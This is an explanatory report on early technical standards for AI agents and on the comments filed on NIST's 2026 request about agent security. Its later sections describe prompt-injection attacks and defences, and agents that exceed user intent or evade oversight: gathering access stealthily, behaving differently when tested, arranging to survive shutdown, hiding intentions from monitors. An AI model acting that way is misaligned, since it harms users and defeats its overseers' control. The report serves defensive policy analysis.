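# Who shapes early technical standards for autonomous AI agents, and with what effect

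## What agent standards are and why early ones tend to last

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it plan and take actions, such as calling tools or changing files, with limited human supervision. For example, a chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can also book it, pay for it and add it to a calendar. A technical standard is a published specification or set of practices that many organisations follow, whether or not the law requires it.

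Standards for agents are very new. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Since then companies, industry consortia, international bodies and the US government have started work on others. They have not agreed whether an agent's security lies in the systems around it, in the daily work of the organisation that runs it or in the agent's own conduct. Their early choices may last a long time, for reasons economists worked out in the 1980s.

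### What there is to standardise

The closest thing to an official American definition of an AI agent comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, so it excludes programs that only look up documents and answer from them.

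An agent that handles a company's supplier invoices might read an email, find the matching order in a database and schedule a payment. Its request to the database needs an agreed format. Without a shared one, developers have to write a separate connector for every pair of agent and tool, so ten agents and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared format, such as the one MCP supplies, each agent and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 60.

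*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people conflate under the word "identity": the trained model, the configured agent, the copy running on a particular machine, and the authority a person or company has delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once, so the question "Which agent paid this invoice?" can have several correct answers. A standard has to specify which one a bank or an auditor should get.

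If the invoice agent delegates part of its job to a sub-agent, it should pass on only some of its own permissions. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf, handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for checking a whole chain of them. They also cite figures suggesting that ordinary practice is cruder: only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords used by several programs.

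Shared keys also make logs less useful, since a record that "the finance key" made a payment does not identify which program used the key. A logging standard would specify what a system records about each action and how long the operator keeps it. A testing standard would specify which attacks an evaluator tries and what counts as failure. The obvious attack to test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as a line in the invoice email telling it to pay into a different account. For incident reports, the open questions are what an organisation must report, to whom and how soon. NIST's notice includes questions on monitoring, assessing a system's security, detecting incidents after deployment and undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

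### Documents of different force

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, tells developers that "standard" has no single agreed definition. The word covers documents that bind people in different ways.

A protocol is a standard for how systems format and exchange messages. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the boundary between protocols and standards as blurred, because a protocol often becomes a standard simply through adoption. Protocols need little enforcement because a tool that uses the wrong message format does not work, and its developer quickly finds out.

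A company can ignore voluntary government guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, without breaking the law or causing its software to fail. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes standards, certifications and codes of conduct as "soft law", as distinct from the hard law of statutes and regulations. Soft law can become compulsory for anyone who wants a government contract if the buyer writes it into the purchasing terms.

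A control overlay adapts a standard selection of security and privacy controls to one kind of system. A control is a single safeguard, such as limiting each account to the access its task requires. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, and has used it to draw up baselines, which are ready-made selections for organisations to start from. An overlay can add controls to a baseline, drop them or fill in particular values, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*. By NIST's definition, the result may be stricter or looser than the baseline.

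In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed overlays for AI, listed single-agent and multi-agent systems among the cases to cover, and invited outsiders to help draft them in a chat channel. NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. The US administration has used "super intelligence" as its official term for all AI since September 2026, and in federal documents the term does not mean AI beyond human ability.

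A certifiable standard contains requirements that someone can check and vouch for. These may apply to a product or to an organisation's way of working. The engineering body IEEE wrote the wireless standard 802.11, but an industry group, the Wi-Fi Alliance, built the tests that a device must pass before its maker may print the Wi-Fi logo on the box. *Part I*, the opening of an online guide to standards law, gives the example of OpenChain, a standard for how organisations comply with open-source licences. OpenChain lists what a compliance programme should include and lets each company decide how to supply it. The company certifies itself and shows its paperwork to any customer who asks. This certificate is evidence that the company has a process, but not that the process works.

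### Who writes them

The usual way to classify technology standards comes from the lawyer Brad Biddle. To explain what he called a "bewildering variety" of ways to make them, his *No Standard for Standards* (2017) sorts them by source: formal standards organisations, consortia and single companies.

Formal organisations have some direct or indirect authority from governments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has begun work on standards specifically for agents. Companies lobby their national member body rather than voting directly in ISO or IEC, and *Part I* notes that they sometimes have to carry votes they disagree with. But World Trade Organization agreements favour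 these standards over national ones.

Consortia are industry-led and have no official status. One example is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry-funded body under the Linux Foundation that has overseen MCP since December 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols and reserves no seats for governments, also fits this category. An individual has submitted a draft on agent identity to one of its working groups, which has not so far adopted it. The OpenID Foundation, known for standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another, has proposed ways for an agent to act openly on a person's behalf instead of posing as that person. OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, fits the category only loosely. It publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in agent applications, with advice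 on each, but no protocol.

A single promoter is a company that develops a specification by itself and persuades others to use it. Anthropic did this with MCP and handed it to the AAIF thirteen months later, so the best-known agent standard has already moved from one of Biddle's categories to another. NIST doesn't fit neatly into any of them because it is a government agency that writes its own guidance.

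In *Linux Foundation is Eating the World*, Biddle reports that he and colleagues identified 251 standards in a single laptop in a 2010 count. Consortia had developed 44% of them, formal bodies 36% and single companies 20%. He describes formal standardisation as slow and most successful once the market has settled on a technology, and says that the technologies that reach it have often won acceptance in a consortium first. If agent standards follow that pattern, formal bodies will mostly ratify choices that others have made.

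### The economics of staying put

A protocol is worth more to each user when more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Changing to another protocol also involves switching costs, such as rewriting software, retraining staff, and running two systems for a while. Together, network effects and switching costs can keep a poor standard in place long after a better one exists.

For example, suppose a user's benefit from a protocol is *a* + *b* × *n*, where *a* is the protocol's value by itself, *b* is the value each other adopter adds and *n* is the number of other adopters. An old protocol has *a* = 2, *b* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, so each user gets 2 + 10 = 12. A more secure rival has *a* = 5 and the same *b*. All 101 users would get 5 + 10 = 15 if they switched together, but a user who switches first gets only 5, so none of them will switch alone.

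What a user should do depends on how many others have already gone:

| Others on the new protocol | Benefit of staying | Benefit of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 35 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 15 |

Moving is the sensible choice only above 35, so the whole difficulty is recruiting roughly the first third of users. A switching cost of 2 per user makes this harder by raising the break-even point from 35 to 45. If the cost exceeds 3, moving is not worthwhile even if everyone moves together, so the old protocol stays.

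Timing also matters in this example. If the more secure protocol had appeared when each user of the old one had only 20 fellow users, staying would have been worth 4 and moving alone 5, so people would have switched one by one without coordinating. With 30 fellow users, they would no longer have done so. MCP had more than 70,000 servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, about fifteen months after its release, so the period in which users would switch on their own may be short.

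Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a secure protocol may do an adopter almost no good unless everyone else adopts it too. Checking the signature on a message, for example, is useless if nobody signs. The benefit of security then belongs in *b*, rather than in *a*, where the example counted it as something the first mover gets at once. If the new protocol has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.13, universal adoption still yields 15, but the first mover gets only 2. The old protocol offers at least that much however few people use it, so an improvement like this does not spread by itself at any stage.

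Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard could trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this cannot happen when all firms want the same thing and know it. Suppose the 101 users in the example know they all want to switch, and decide in turn. The last will switch if the other 100 have, the one before can count on that, and so on back to the first, who can therefore switch with confidence. The trap requires incomplete information. A firm that would gladly switch may wait because it cannot tell whether the others would, and they may all be waiting for the same reason. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". They also considered how far firms could overcome it by talking to one another, which is a fair part of what standards bodies are for.

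*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) considers the case where users can only move gradually. Early movers then bear a disproportionate share of the disadvantage of being incompatible, which again favours the old standard. But the theory doesn't imply that the first standard always wins. Newcomers may instead rush to a new standard and strand the people who invested in the old one, an outcome the paper calls "excess momentum".

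Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology. The favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly an inferior layout that survived because typists had learned it. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, recount that Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence for that story and argued that markets usually settle on the best available technology, provided the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can easily settle the question. Doing so would require something like an experiment that randomly assigned early leads to technologies of clearly different quality.

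The arithmetic also leaves out several ways users can switch protocols. They can build a gateway, which translates between the two protocols, so that anyone who switches early can still reach most of the old network. They can support both protocols at once, as shops accept several payment cards. A dominant company or a large customer can choose for everyone. A government can order the change, as the US Federal Communications Commission did when it coordinated the move from analogue to digital television. Users can also agree on a date and switch together. On 1 January 1983, the operators of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, permanently disabled its original protocol and switched to TCP/IP.

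These remedies have drawbacks. The gateway is a doubtful remedy for security problems, because Bucknall and colleagues warn that continuing to support an insecure older version can itself give attackers a way in. Farrell and Simcoe write that a government mandate can lock in whichever standard the government happened to favour.

This applies most directly to protocols. Network effects are weaker for overlays and risk frameworks, because a company gains little from a rival adopting the same one, but switching costs are no lower. Once a company has trained its staff, written its contracts and organised its audits around one list of controls, it will switch only if another list is much better.

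## Who answered the US government's questions on agent security

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a request for information on the security of AI agents. Agencies issue these calls for written comments before they draft guidance. Anyone could reply until 9 March, and the comments went into a public docket, NIST-2025-0035. The docket is therefore a good record of who wanted to shape American guidance on agents and what they asked for, but a much weaker record of who succeeded.

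### What NIST asked

NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes. It also asked people to leave out general AI security, ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It already had separate draft guidance for AI developers on that last subject. The notice gave a working definition of an agent, but Anthropic (2026) wrote that the term has no settled definition yet and called this in some ways a healthy sign.

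NIST also narrowed its focus to the risks of having a machine-learning model inside the system, setting aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. It described three such risks. First, an attacker may manipulate the model's data, by poisoning what it learns from or by prompt injection while the agent is running. Second, someone may have built a backdoor into the model. Third, an agent that nobody has tampered with may still cause a security failure, for example through "specification gaming", where it satisfies the letter of an instruction in a way its author did not want, such as deleting invoices when told to clear an invoice queue.

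The notice contained 24 lettered questions in five groups. NIST marked nine of them as priorities for respondents with little time:

| Group | Subject | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats | Which threats are unique to agents; how they are changing |
| 2 | Security practices | Which controls help and how mature they are; which existing cybersecurity guidelines apply |
| 3 | Assessment | How to find risks during development and detect incidents later; how to assess a particular system |
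| 4 | Deployment environments | How to limit an agent's access, undo its actions and monitor its surroundings |
| 5 | Policy, research and other countries | None |

Several subjects therefore became optional: the special risks of systems with many agents, the documentation that model developers should give to companies building on their models, and agents' dealings with people who are not using them. NIST did not ask who should pay for security or who should be liable when an agent causes harm.

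Some of the wording also invited particular answers. NIST asked which existing guidelines apply to agents, which made it natural to propose extending them, although it did ask in a follow-up whether existing practice might sometimes be unsuitable. It gave "approvals for consequential actions" as an example of human oversight, and many commenters recommended such approvals. It also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, answered that mandatory disclosures could give attackers a roadmap (CCIA, 2026).

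### How many people answered

Just after the deadline, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had submitted comments, according to the docket. Three months later, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) put the number of "substantive" comments at over 80 in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington.

The two figures almost certainly count different things. NIST had promised to post only "relevant" comments and had asked people not to send duplicates. Documents in the docket are numbered, and the highest number among the comments that Wallsten and Oh Lam link to is 535. This suggests that NIST received more than 930 submissions and posted somewhat over 500 documents, of which the reviewers found about 80 worth their readers' attention. They don't explain how they decided which comments were "substantive",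 and they describe their series as a selection of filings "of interest to tech policy nerds".

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's own account of the responses, published in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5. According to its abstract, commenters "widely agreed" that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. The abstract doesn't give the number of comments or break them down by sector, so "widely" could refer to most of 930 submissions or most of a much smaller group. Peter Cihon, one of the report's five authors, was also the contact for the original notice. The same office wrote the questions and summarised the answers, which is normal for a consultation but leaves outsiders relying on its judgement of which views were common.

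### Who they were

The Technology Policy Institute's review links to 72 comments from 71 filers, counting joint filings once. Sorted by type, with some judgement at the edges, they look like this:

| Type of filer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 33 | Google, OpenAI, Okta, Salesforce |
| Trade and industry associations | 12 | BSA, USTelecom |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 6 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Partnership on AI |
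| Consultancies and defence contractors | 5 | PwC, Lockheed Martin |
| University groups | 4 | MIT, Wharton |
| Standards bodies and public agencies | 3 | Japan's national body for AI standards, California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Other companies | 2 | JPMorgan Chase, Nielsen |
| Small projects and groups that are hard to classify | 6 | Aegis Protocol |

Companies and their associations make up 52 of the 71, or nearly three-quarters. The technology companies include model developers, cloud providers, security software vendors, and firms such as Docusign and Intuit that are adding agents to existing products. JPMorgan Chase also responded, and two banking trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, submitted a joint comment.

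The list contains no hospital, insurer, electricity company, trade union or consumer organisation. The Consumer Technology Association is a trade association of technology companies. Some of the missing groups may have written comments that are among the hundreds the review leaves out, since the list also omits several organisations that certainly prepared responses. These include the Computing Research Association, which has more than 270 member organisations (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026, *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*), the security think tank CNAS (2026) and the Integrity Institute. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, is missing too. It also sits on an industry working group at the Agentic AI Foundation, so it takes part in more than one effort to write agent standards.

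People writing for tiny companies also responded. Taylor (2026), in *Docket NIST-2025-0035*, wrote as the founder of TrustMyBot, which develops certification for agents that buy and sell. He argued that agent security lacks a layer that assesses whether an agent is fit to do business, which is close to what TrustMyBot offers. Piller (2026), the founder of Experiential AGI, argued in *Response to NIST Request for Information* that NIST should treat the relationship between person and machine as the basic unit of security.

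Larger companies also tended to recommend what they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on those names. The mix of remedies in the docket therefore partly reflects what companies already sell. The companies may well be right, since a company that has spent years on a problem knows more about it than most.

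In its public announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST asked for insights from "industry, academia, and the security community", which helps to explain the mix of respondents. A useful reply also took staff time and a good deal of technical knowledge. Twilio, Autodesk and PwC answered all 24 questions. Of the eleven trade associations on the institute's list, not counting the model developers' Frontier Model Forum, ten answered the questions about policy and the government's role. The exception was ACT, which represents small app developers and answered only a handful of the priority questions on threats, controls and assessment.

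### What most of them wanted

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing guidance instead of starting again. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and CSET, among others, wanted overlays or profiles that would adapt documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework and the 800-53 catalogue of controls. This is probably partly because a company that has built its audits around the NIST catalogue can add an overlay for agents to them, but would need a second set of audits for a separate framework.

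Riggs and colleagues found a similar consensus that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. On incident reporting, for example, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal rules do not fit cases where an agent causes harm while using access its operator properly granted. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier from an account it is allowed to use, nobody has broken in, so a security team trained to look for intruders may not count the payment as an incident.

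Nearly all the trade associations also asked for guidance that is voluntary and "risk-based", meaning stricter for an agent that can move money than for one that sorts email. TechNet (2026), the comment of a network of technology executives, and CCIA both cited aviation as a model, arguing that its regulators set the safety results they want and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Economists' concern about lock-in also appears in TechNet's warning, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which are best.

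NIST does not regulate, so its guidance would be voluntary even without the request. But Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect. A court hearing a negligence case may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may write it into their terms. Some of the associations support using procurement this way. CCIA asked the government to use its purchasing power to favour systems that are secure by design, and TechNet asked for references to consensus standards in procurement guidance. They object to legal mandates on everyone but accept requirements for companies that sell to the government.

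Many commenters wanted NIST to settle how agents identify themselves. The commenters introduced this subject, as the word "identity" does not appear in NIST's notice. The OpenID Foundation (2026) called identity a "critical and underexamined" part of agent security. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson also wanted agents to have credentials that others can check, with limited permissions that an operator can cancel quickly.

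TechNet said that a company often cannot tell which agent it is dealing with, who deployed it, what it is allowed to do or on whose behalf it is acting. It added that this matters even without an attacker, because tracing an authorised agent's harmful mistake takes the same records as tracing an intrusion. The software association BSA asked NIST to study "cryptographic chains of custody", which would document what an agent has authority to do. These chains would help with handovers between agents, for which Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use.

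Enforcing limits outside the model also had broad support. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum argued for at least one "deterministic" layer, meaning ordinary software that applies a fixed rule and always gives the same result. In the invoice example, the payment program would refuse any account that is not on an approved list, even if a hidden instruction had fooled the agent. The evidence for such a layer is strong. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that two of the think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

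Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked for agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers use fewer computing resources, but they share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel can reach beyond its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder.

Few commenters thought external limits were enough. CCIA compared them to the seatbelts and brakes in a car, which still needs a driver who can see a hazard. It also wanted developers to train models to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted data, and people to approve financial transfers but not routine lookups. Docusign described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. Several commenters also pointed out that logging and monitoring, which much of this depends on, are still immature.

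### Where they disagreed

ACT warned NIST against assuming that everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies. Guidance written with those companies in mind could shut out small developers. For instance, a firm of five people could not afford to follow a recommendation to have staff watch an agent's activity around the clock, though the expense would be minor for Amazon.

ACT and TechNet both raised the effect on competition directly, although Wallsten and Oh Lam credit only ACT with doing so. TechNet warned against "pay to play" identity schemes, in which a developer must buy a certificate or join a private registry before other systems will trust its agents. It also wanted protection against intermediaries that block unidentified agents by default or charge them for access. TechNet's members include some very large companies, so small companies are not the only ones concerned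 about competition.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any company could capture the process for now. They argue that the filings come from so many layers of the industry that no single firm's preferences would define the result. That variety is only partly reassuring, because it does not make the market competitive, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon each operate at several of those layers. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about what happens after NIST chooses, because the company whose identity design becomes the default would gain a lasting advantage over everyone whose products have to work with it.

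The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, called for minimum engineering requirements, whereas the trade associations had asked for flexibility. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites reports of state-sponsored hackers using Google's AI and of OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be "solved" for agents that browse the web. If that view is right, waiting for the best technique to emerge is risky, because companies are deploying agents in the meantime. The academics of the Computing Community Consortium took a middle position, asking NIST to create incentives for companies to design security in from the start.

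The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, proposed a standard system of credentials for the people and organisations that may use AI's most powerful cyber capabilities. Each AI company currently runs its own programme, with criteria that outsiders cannot see and approvals that other companies do not recognise. The proposal comes close to misuse, a subject NIST had asked people to leave out, but the foundation presented it as an answer to questions about adoption and controls. So the notice's limits did not fully determine what people wrote about.

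Others thought that NIST, or most of its correspondents, defined security too narrowly. A small group called The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), called NIST's approach "dangerously incomplete", arguing that a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm through its behaviour. Scholars at Princeton argued more moderately, in *RFC AI Agent Security*, that unreliable behaviour is itself a security weakness, even without an attacker, and expected most respondents to concentrate on other risks. NIST's notice had listed the behaviour of uncompromised models among its concerns, so the complaint applies better to the other comments than to the notice.

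### What a count of comments can show

Counting comments overstates the support for some opinions. CCIA and TechNet both recommended the same industry coalition's security principles, praised the same British testing software, drew the same comparison with aviation and asked for a national privacy law. They may have reached these views separately, but a company that belongs to both associations and also files its own comment can appear in a tally three times, while an individual appears once. Counting also gives a page of general advice the same weight as a detailed report of real attacks, although NIST's staff would presumably learn more from the report.

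Agreement between the comments and later guidance would not prove influence either. The most common request was for additions to existing frameworks, but NIST had already proposed such additions, in the form of control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems, in August 2025, five months before it asked for comments. Amazon and Microsoft may have encouraged NIST to continue in March 2026, but they did not give it the idea. The docket also leaves out meetings, phone calls and messages in the overlay project's chat channel. A company with access to NIST's staff might have made its case through those and written only a short formal comment.

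A filer's influence on NIST is easier to trace when few others made the same request. Dozens of filers could claim some credit if NIST recommended identities for agents, but only a few, including GoDaddy, might have prompted a recommendation to tie agents' names to internet domains. Even then, someone would have to check that NIST had not already been planning it.

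## Whether agent security is framed as infrastructure, operations or agent conduct

The commenters agreed on many controls but agreed less on what counts as a security failure and who must prevent it. Their views fit three framings. Under an infrastructure framing, security depends on the systems around the agent, such as identity, credentials, isolation and protocols. Under an operations framing, it depends on continuing work by the deploying organisation, such as monitoring, approving actions and responding to incidents. Under a conduct framing, it also depends on what an agent that nobody has attacked chooses to do within its permissions.

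The three framings separate security controls by who has to act. The commenters did not use these labels or group themselves this way, and most of the longer submissions fall under at least two framings. NIST, by contrast, grouped controls by where they are applied, and its question on security practices listed model-level controls, system-level controls and human oversight. NIST counted continuous monitoring as a system-level control, but this section places it under operations because someone has to deal with the alerts.

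### Infrastructure: controls around the agent

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It starts with the fact that many users now give an agent their own password, API key or session cookie, so the agent logs in as them. The foundation's members reported private equity firms whose agents research planned mergers through a partner's account, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then cannot show whether the person or the agent acted.

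Under the foundation's remedy, the company first registers the agent by giving it its own credentials, which link it to its software and to the person or organisation it acts for. To use a tool, the agent sends a request to a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the company's systems. The gateway checks the agent's identity and that the tool is genuine, then issues a token, a digital pass that covers only that tool and that operation and expires within minutes. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent gets a token with narrower permissions.

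The OpenID Foundation uses the term "zero standing privilege" to mean that an agent keeps no access between tasks. Its members had seen a live system whose tokens lasted four months. A thief could use one of those tokens for about 17,000 times as long as a ten-minute token.

Isolation limits the damage if these checks fail. The operator runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can reach only certain files and network addresses. Anthropic (2026) singled out the rules on outgoing network traffic, since any data leaving the sandbox is subject to them. It also said that an agent in a tightly restricted sandbox can work with few interruptions, while looser restrictions make the operator rely more on approving individual actions.

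The remaining control is the fixed check outside the model that many commenters wanted. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, the CNAS submission, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) explain it with an agent that has to answer an email from Bob. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the reply to an attacker and include the user's calendar. Before seeing any outside text, one model plans the steps: read the email, write a reply, and send it to Bob. Ordinary code locks that plan, and a second model carries it out.

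The hidden instruction cannot add a step to the plan. But the second model still has to find Bob's address in the email, and it picks up the attacker's instead. Additional code that uses no AI model records where each value came from and checks the address against a list of approved contacts. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the code blocks the message.

Hayum and colleagues expect that most users will not make the effort to write that list, so they want developers and organisations to supply safe rules by default. Fixed rules also work poorly on free text. Code can check an address but cannot easily detect whether a hidden instruction has distorted a summary, so the submission relies on human review in such cases.

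The OpenID Foundation helps to maintain the standards it recommends. It proposed its own OpenID Federation as one way for companies to decide which agents and tools to trust, and the group behind the comment includes people from technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors. But the foundation also listed problems that existing standards do not solve, which suggests it was not only promoting its own. OAuth, which underlies much of the foundation's work, assumes that one person is granting access to one program. It does not cover an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions.

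The Better Identity Coalition also wanted NIST to start with identity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The coalition pointed out that bot detectors are mostly meant to block automated visitors. A shop that uses one has no good way to admit an agent sent by a real customer.

### Operations: work that continues after deployment

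A company can set up most infrastructure controls before an agent starts work, but under the operations framing much of the effort comes later. The Cybersecurity Coalition, commenting from the perspective of companies that deploy and secure agents, stressed logging, monitoring and people's ability to intervene. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary, the coalition argues that an agent's risk depends heavily on its surroundings. The deploying organisation therefore has to assess that risk itself. The coalition also said that testers often find failures within minutes.

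To detect trouble, a security team first records how many requests an agent normally sends, how much data it moves and how much computing power it uses. Software compares new activity with this baseline and raises an alert when the two differ sharply. For example, an invoice agent that usually opens 40 files a day would trigger an alert if it suddenly opened 4,000. The team can then isolate the agent, cancel its credentials and work out what happened.

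Hayum and colleagues think this is likely to work when someone hijacks an agent whose identity and purpose are known. They are less hopeful about agents built to avoid detection, which can slow down to human speed and vary their behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute described a harder case, the "synthetic insider threat". An agent with legitimate access could collect data and credentials in small, permitted steps without ever doing enough at once to raise an alert. The institute argued that an agent able to navigate a complex organisation can also get around its oversight. It wanted security teams to treat a gradual build-up of access as a warning sign, even if no single action looks suspicious. It also wanted monitoring systems to be able to shut an agent down, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a person responds to an alert.

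Wallsten and Oh Lam describe a similar proposal from Elastic, a software company, for an "agentic SOC" (security operations centre) that would learn agents' normal behaviour, isolate suspicious agents and undo their actions before the damage spreads. Elastic's *Agentic SOCs* advertises a platform under the same name. Splunk's *Building AI Trust To Cover Your Biggest Security and Observability Blind Spots* promotes a tool that watches for agents whose behaviour "drifts" from what their owners wanted. Both companies would gain customers if NIST recommended continuous monitoring. But the Partnership on AI and CSET, which sell no monitoring software, agreed with Splunk that logging standards are underdeveloped.

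Human approval is the best-known operational control. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all recommended matching it to the stakes of each action. An organisation sorts actions by their value and by whether it can reverse them, then lets the agent carry out the routine ones and requires a person to approve the rest.

Too many approval requests make people careless. If an agent takes 500 actions in a session and a person spends ten seconds on each, approval takes 83 minutes, and few people will read the last request as closely as the first. The OpenID Foundation and Anthropic warned of this "consent fatigue". Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. It concluded that oversight had shifted rather than decreased. However, the figures don't measure whether people catch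 the actions that matter.

Agents can also ask for approval too rarely. Hayum and colleagues wrote that an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates only "an illusion of oversight". They cited an agent that wiped a user's hard drive after misunderstanding an instruction. Because an agent may not recognise when it should ask, they wanted developers to set fixed criteria for when approval is required, as the default.

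Rollback means undoing what an agent has done. The system saves a copy of the data before each change so that the operator can restore it. This works for files and draft emails, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that nobody can recall a sent message or a settled payment. It called rollback underdeveloped and recommended holding such actions in a queue before they take effect and having a person approve anything irreversible.

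Investigators also need records that still exist when they start looking. Hayum and colleagues suggested voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep data on agents' behaviour, but not the content of their conversations, for a minimum period such as 30 days. Some AI companies may resist this because they attract business customers by promising to store nothing.

### Conduct: harm without an attacker

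Anthropic gave NIST three examples of agents that cause harm even though nobody has attacked them. In one, a user asks an agent to delete emails from last month and from a certain person, meaning only those that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. Another agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by writing it into a calendar invitation. A third cannot open the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

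Each agent had permission for every step it took. Anthropic attributed the poor fit with federal rules to an assumption in NIST's documents that harm comes from either an outside attacker or a person who deliberately misuses the system.

The model developers' Frontier Model Forum (2026) listed "rogue action" among its main concerns but named prompt injection as a core driver of it. To the extent that this is right, better defences against attackers would also reduce harmful conduct by agents. They would not have prevented the email deletions, where the only instruction came from the user. The forum acknowledged that agents can also behave unpredictably on their own, and it asked for work on reliability in high-stakes uses.

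An evaluator tests conduct by giving an agent a realistic task, the permissions it would have in normal use and an opportunity to do something permitted but harmful. The test has to run long enough for small steps to add up. The Future of Life Institute wanted evaluators to look for agents that gather more access than they need, influence what their supervisors see or arrange to survive a shutdown. It also wanted them to compare an agent's behaviour with and without monitoring, since some models can recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic has published tests of whether models recognise consequential actions and whether monitors catch the ones the models miss. It described the coverage so far as "meaningful but incomplete".

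Developers can also train agents to limit themselves, for instance by showing a plan before starting or warning the user before an irreversible step. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of its turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones, but Anthropic conceded that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

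Training can also backfire. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning taught it to hide them. The model kept misbehaving, and its overseers lost a way to detect it. Hayum and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to understand why some behaviour is wrong, and must use monitoring to address the remaining risk.

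Anthropic sells both models and agents, and its position has both drawbacks and advantages for its business. If agent conduct is part of security, model developers have more to test and are accountable for more. But Anthropic also told NIST that the systems around a model determine the damage more reliably than the model does, and customers do much of the work on those systems. It asked the government for measurement and shared vocabulary instead of technical mandates.

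The Future of Life Institute wanted mandatory incident reporting and assessors with no commercial stake in the product. It has no product to sell, but it was founded to warn about dangerous AI, so it is likely to give more attention to deceptive agents than to badly configured ones.

### An agent renews a $1 million contract

The unchecked $1 million renewal that Wallsten and Oh Lam report comes from Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts. Suppose that a company has authorised the agent to renew supplier contracts, nobody has tampered with it, and the purchasing manager had meant to negotiate a lower price first. The three framings lead to different answers:

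| | Infrastructure | Operations | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
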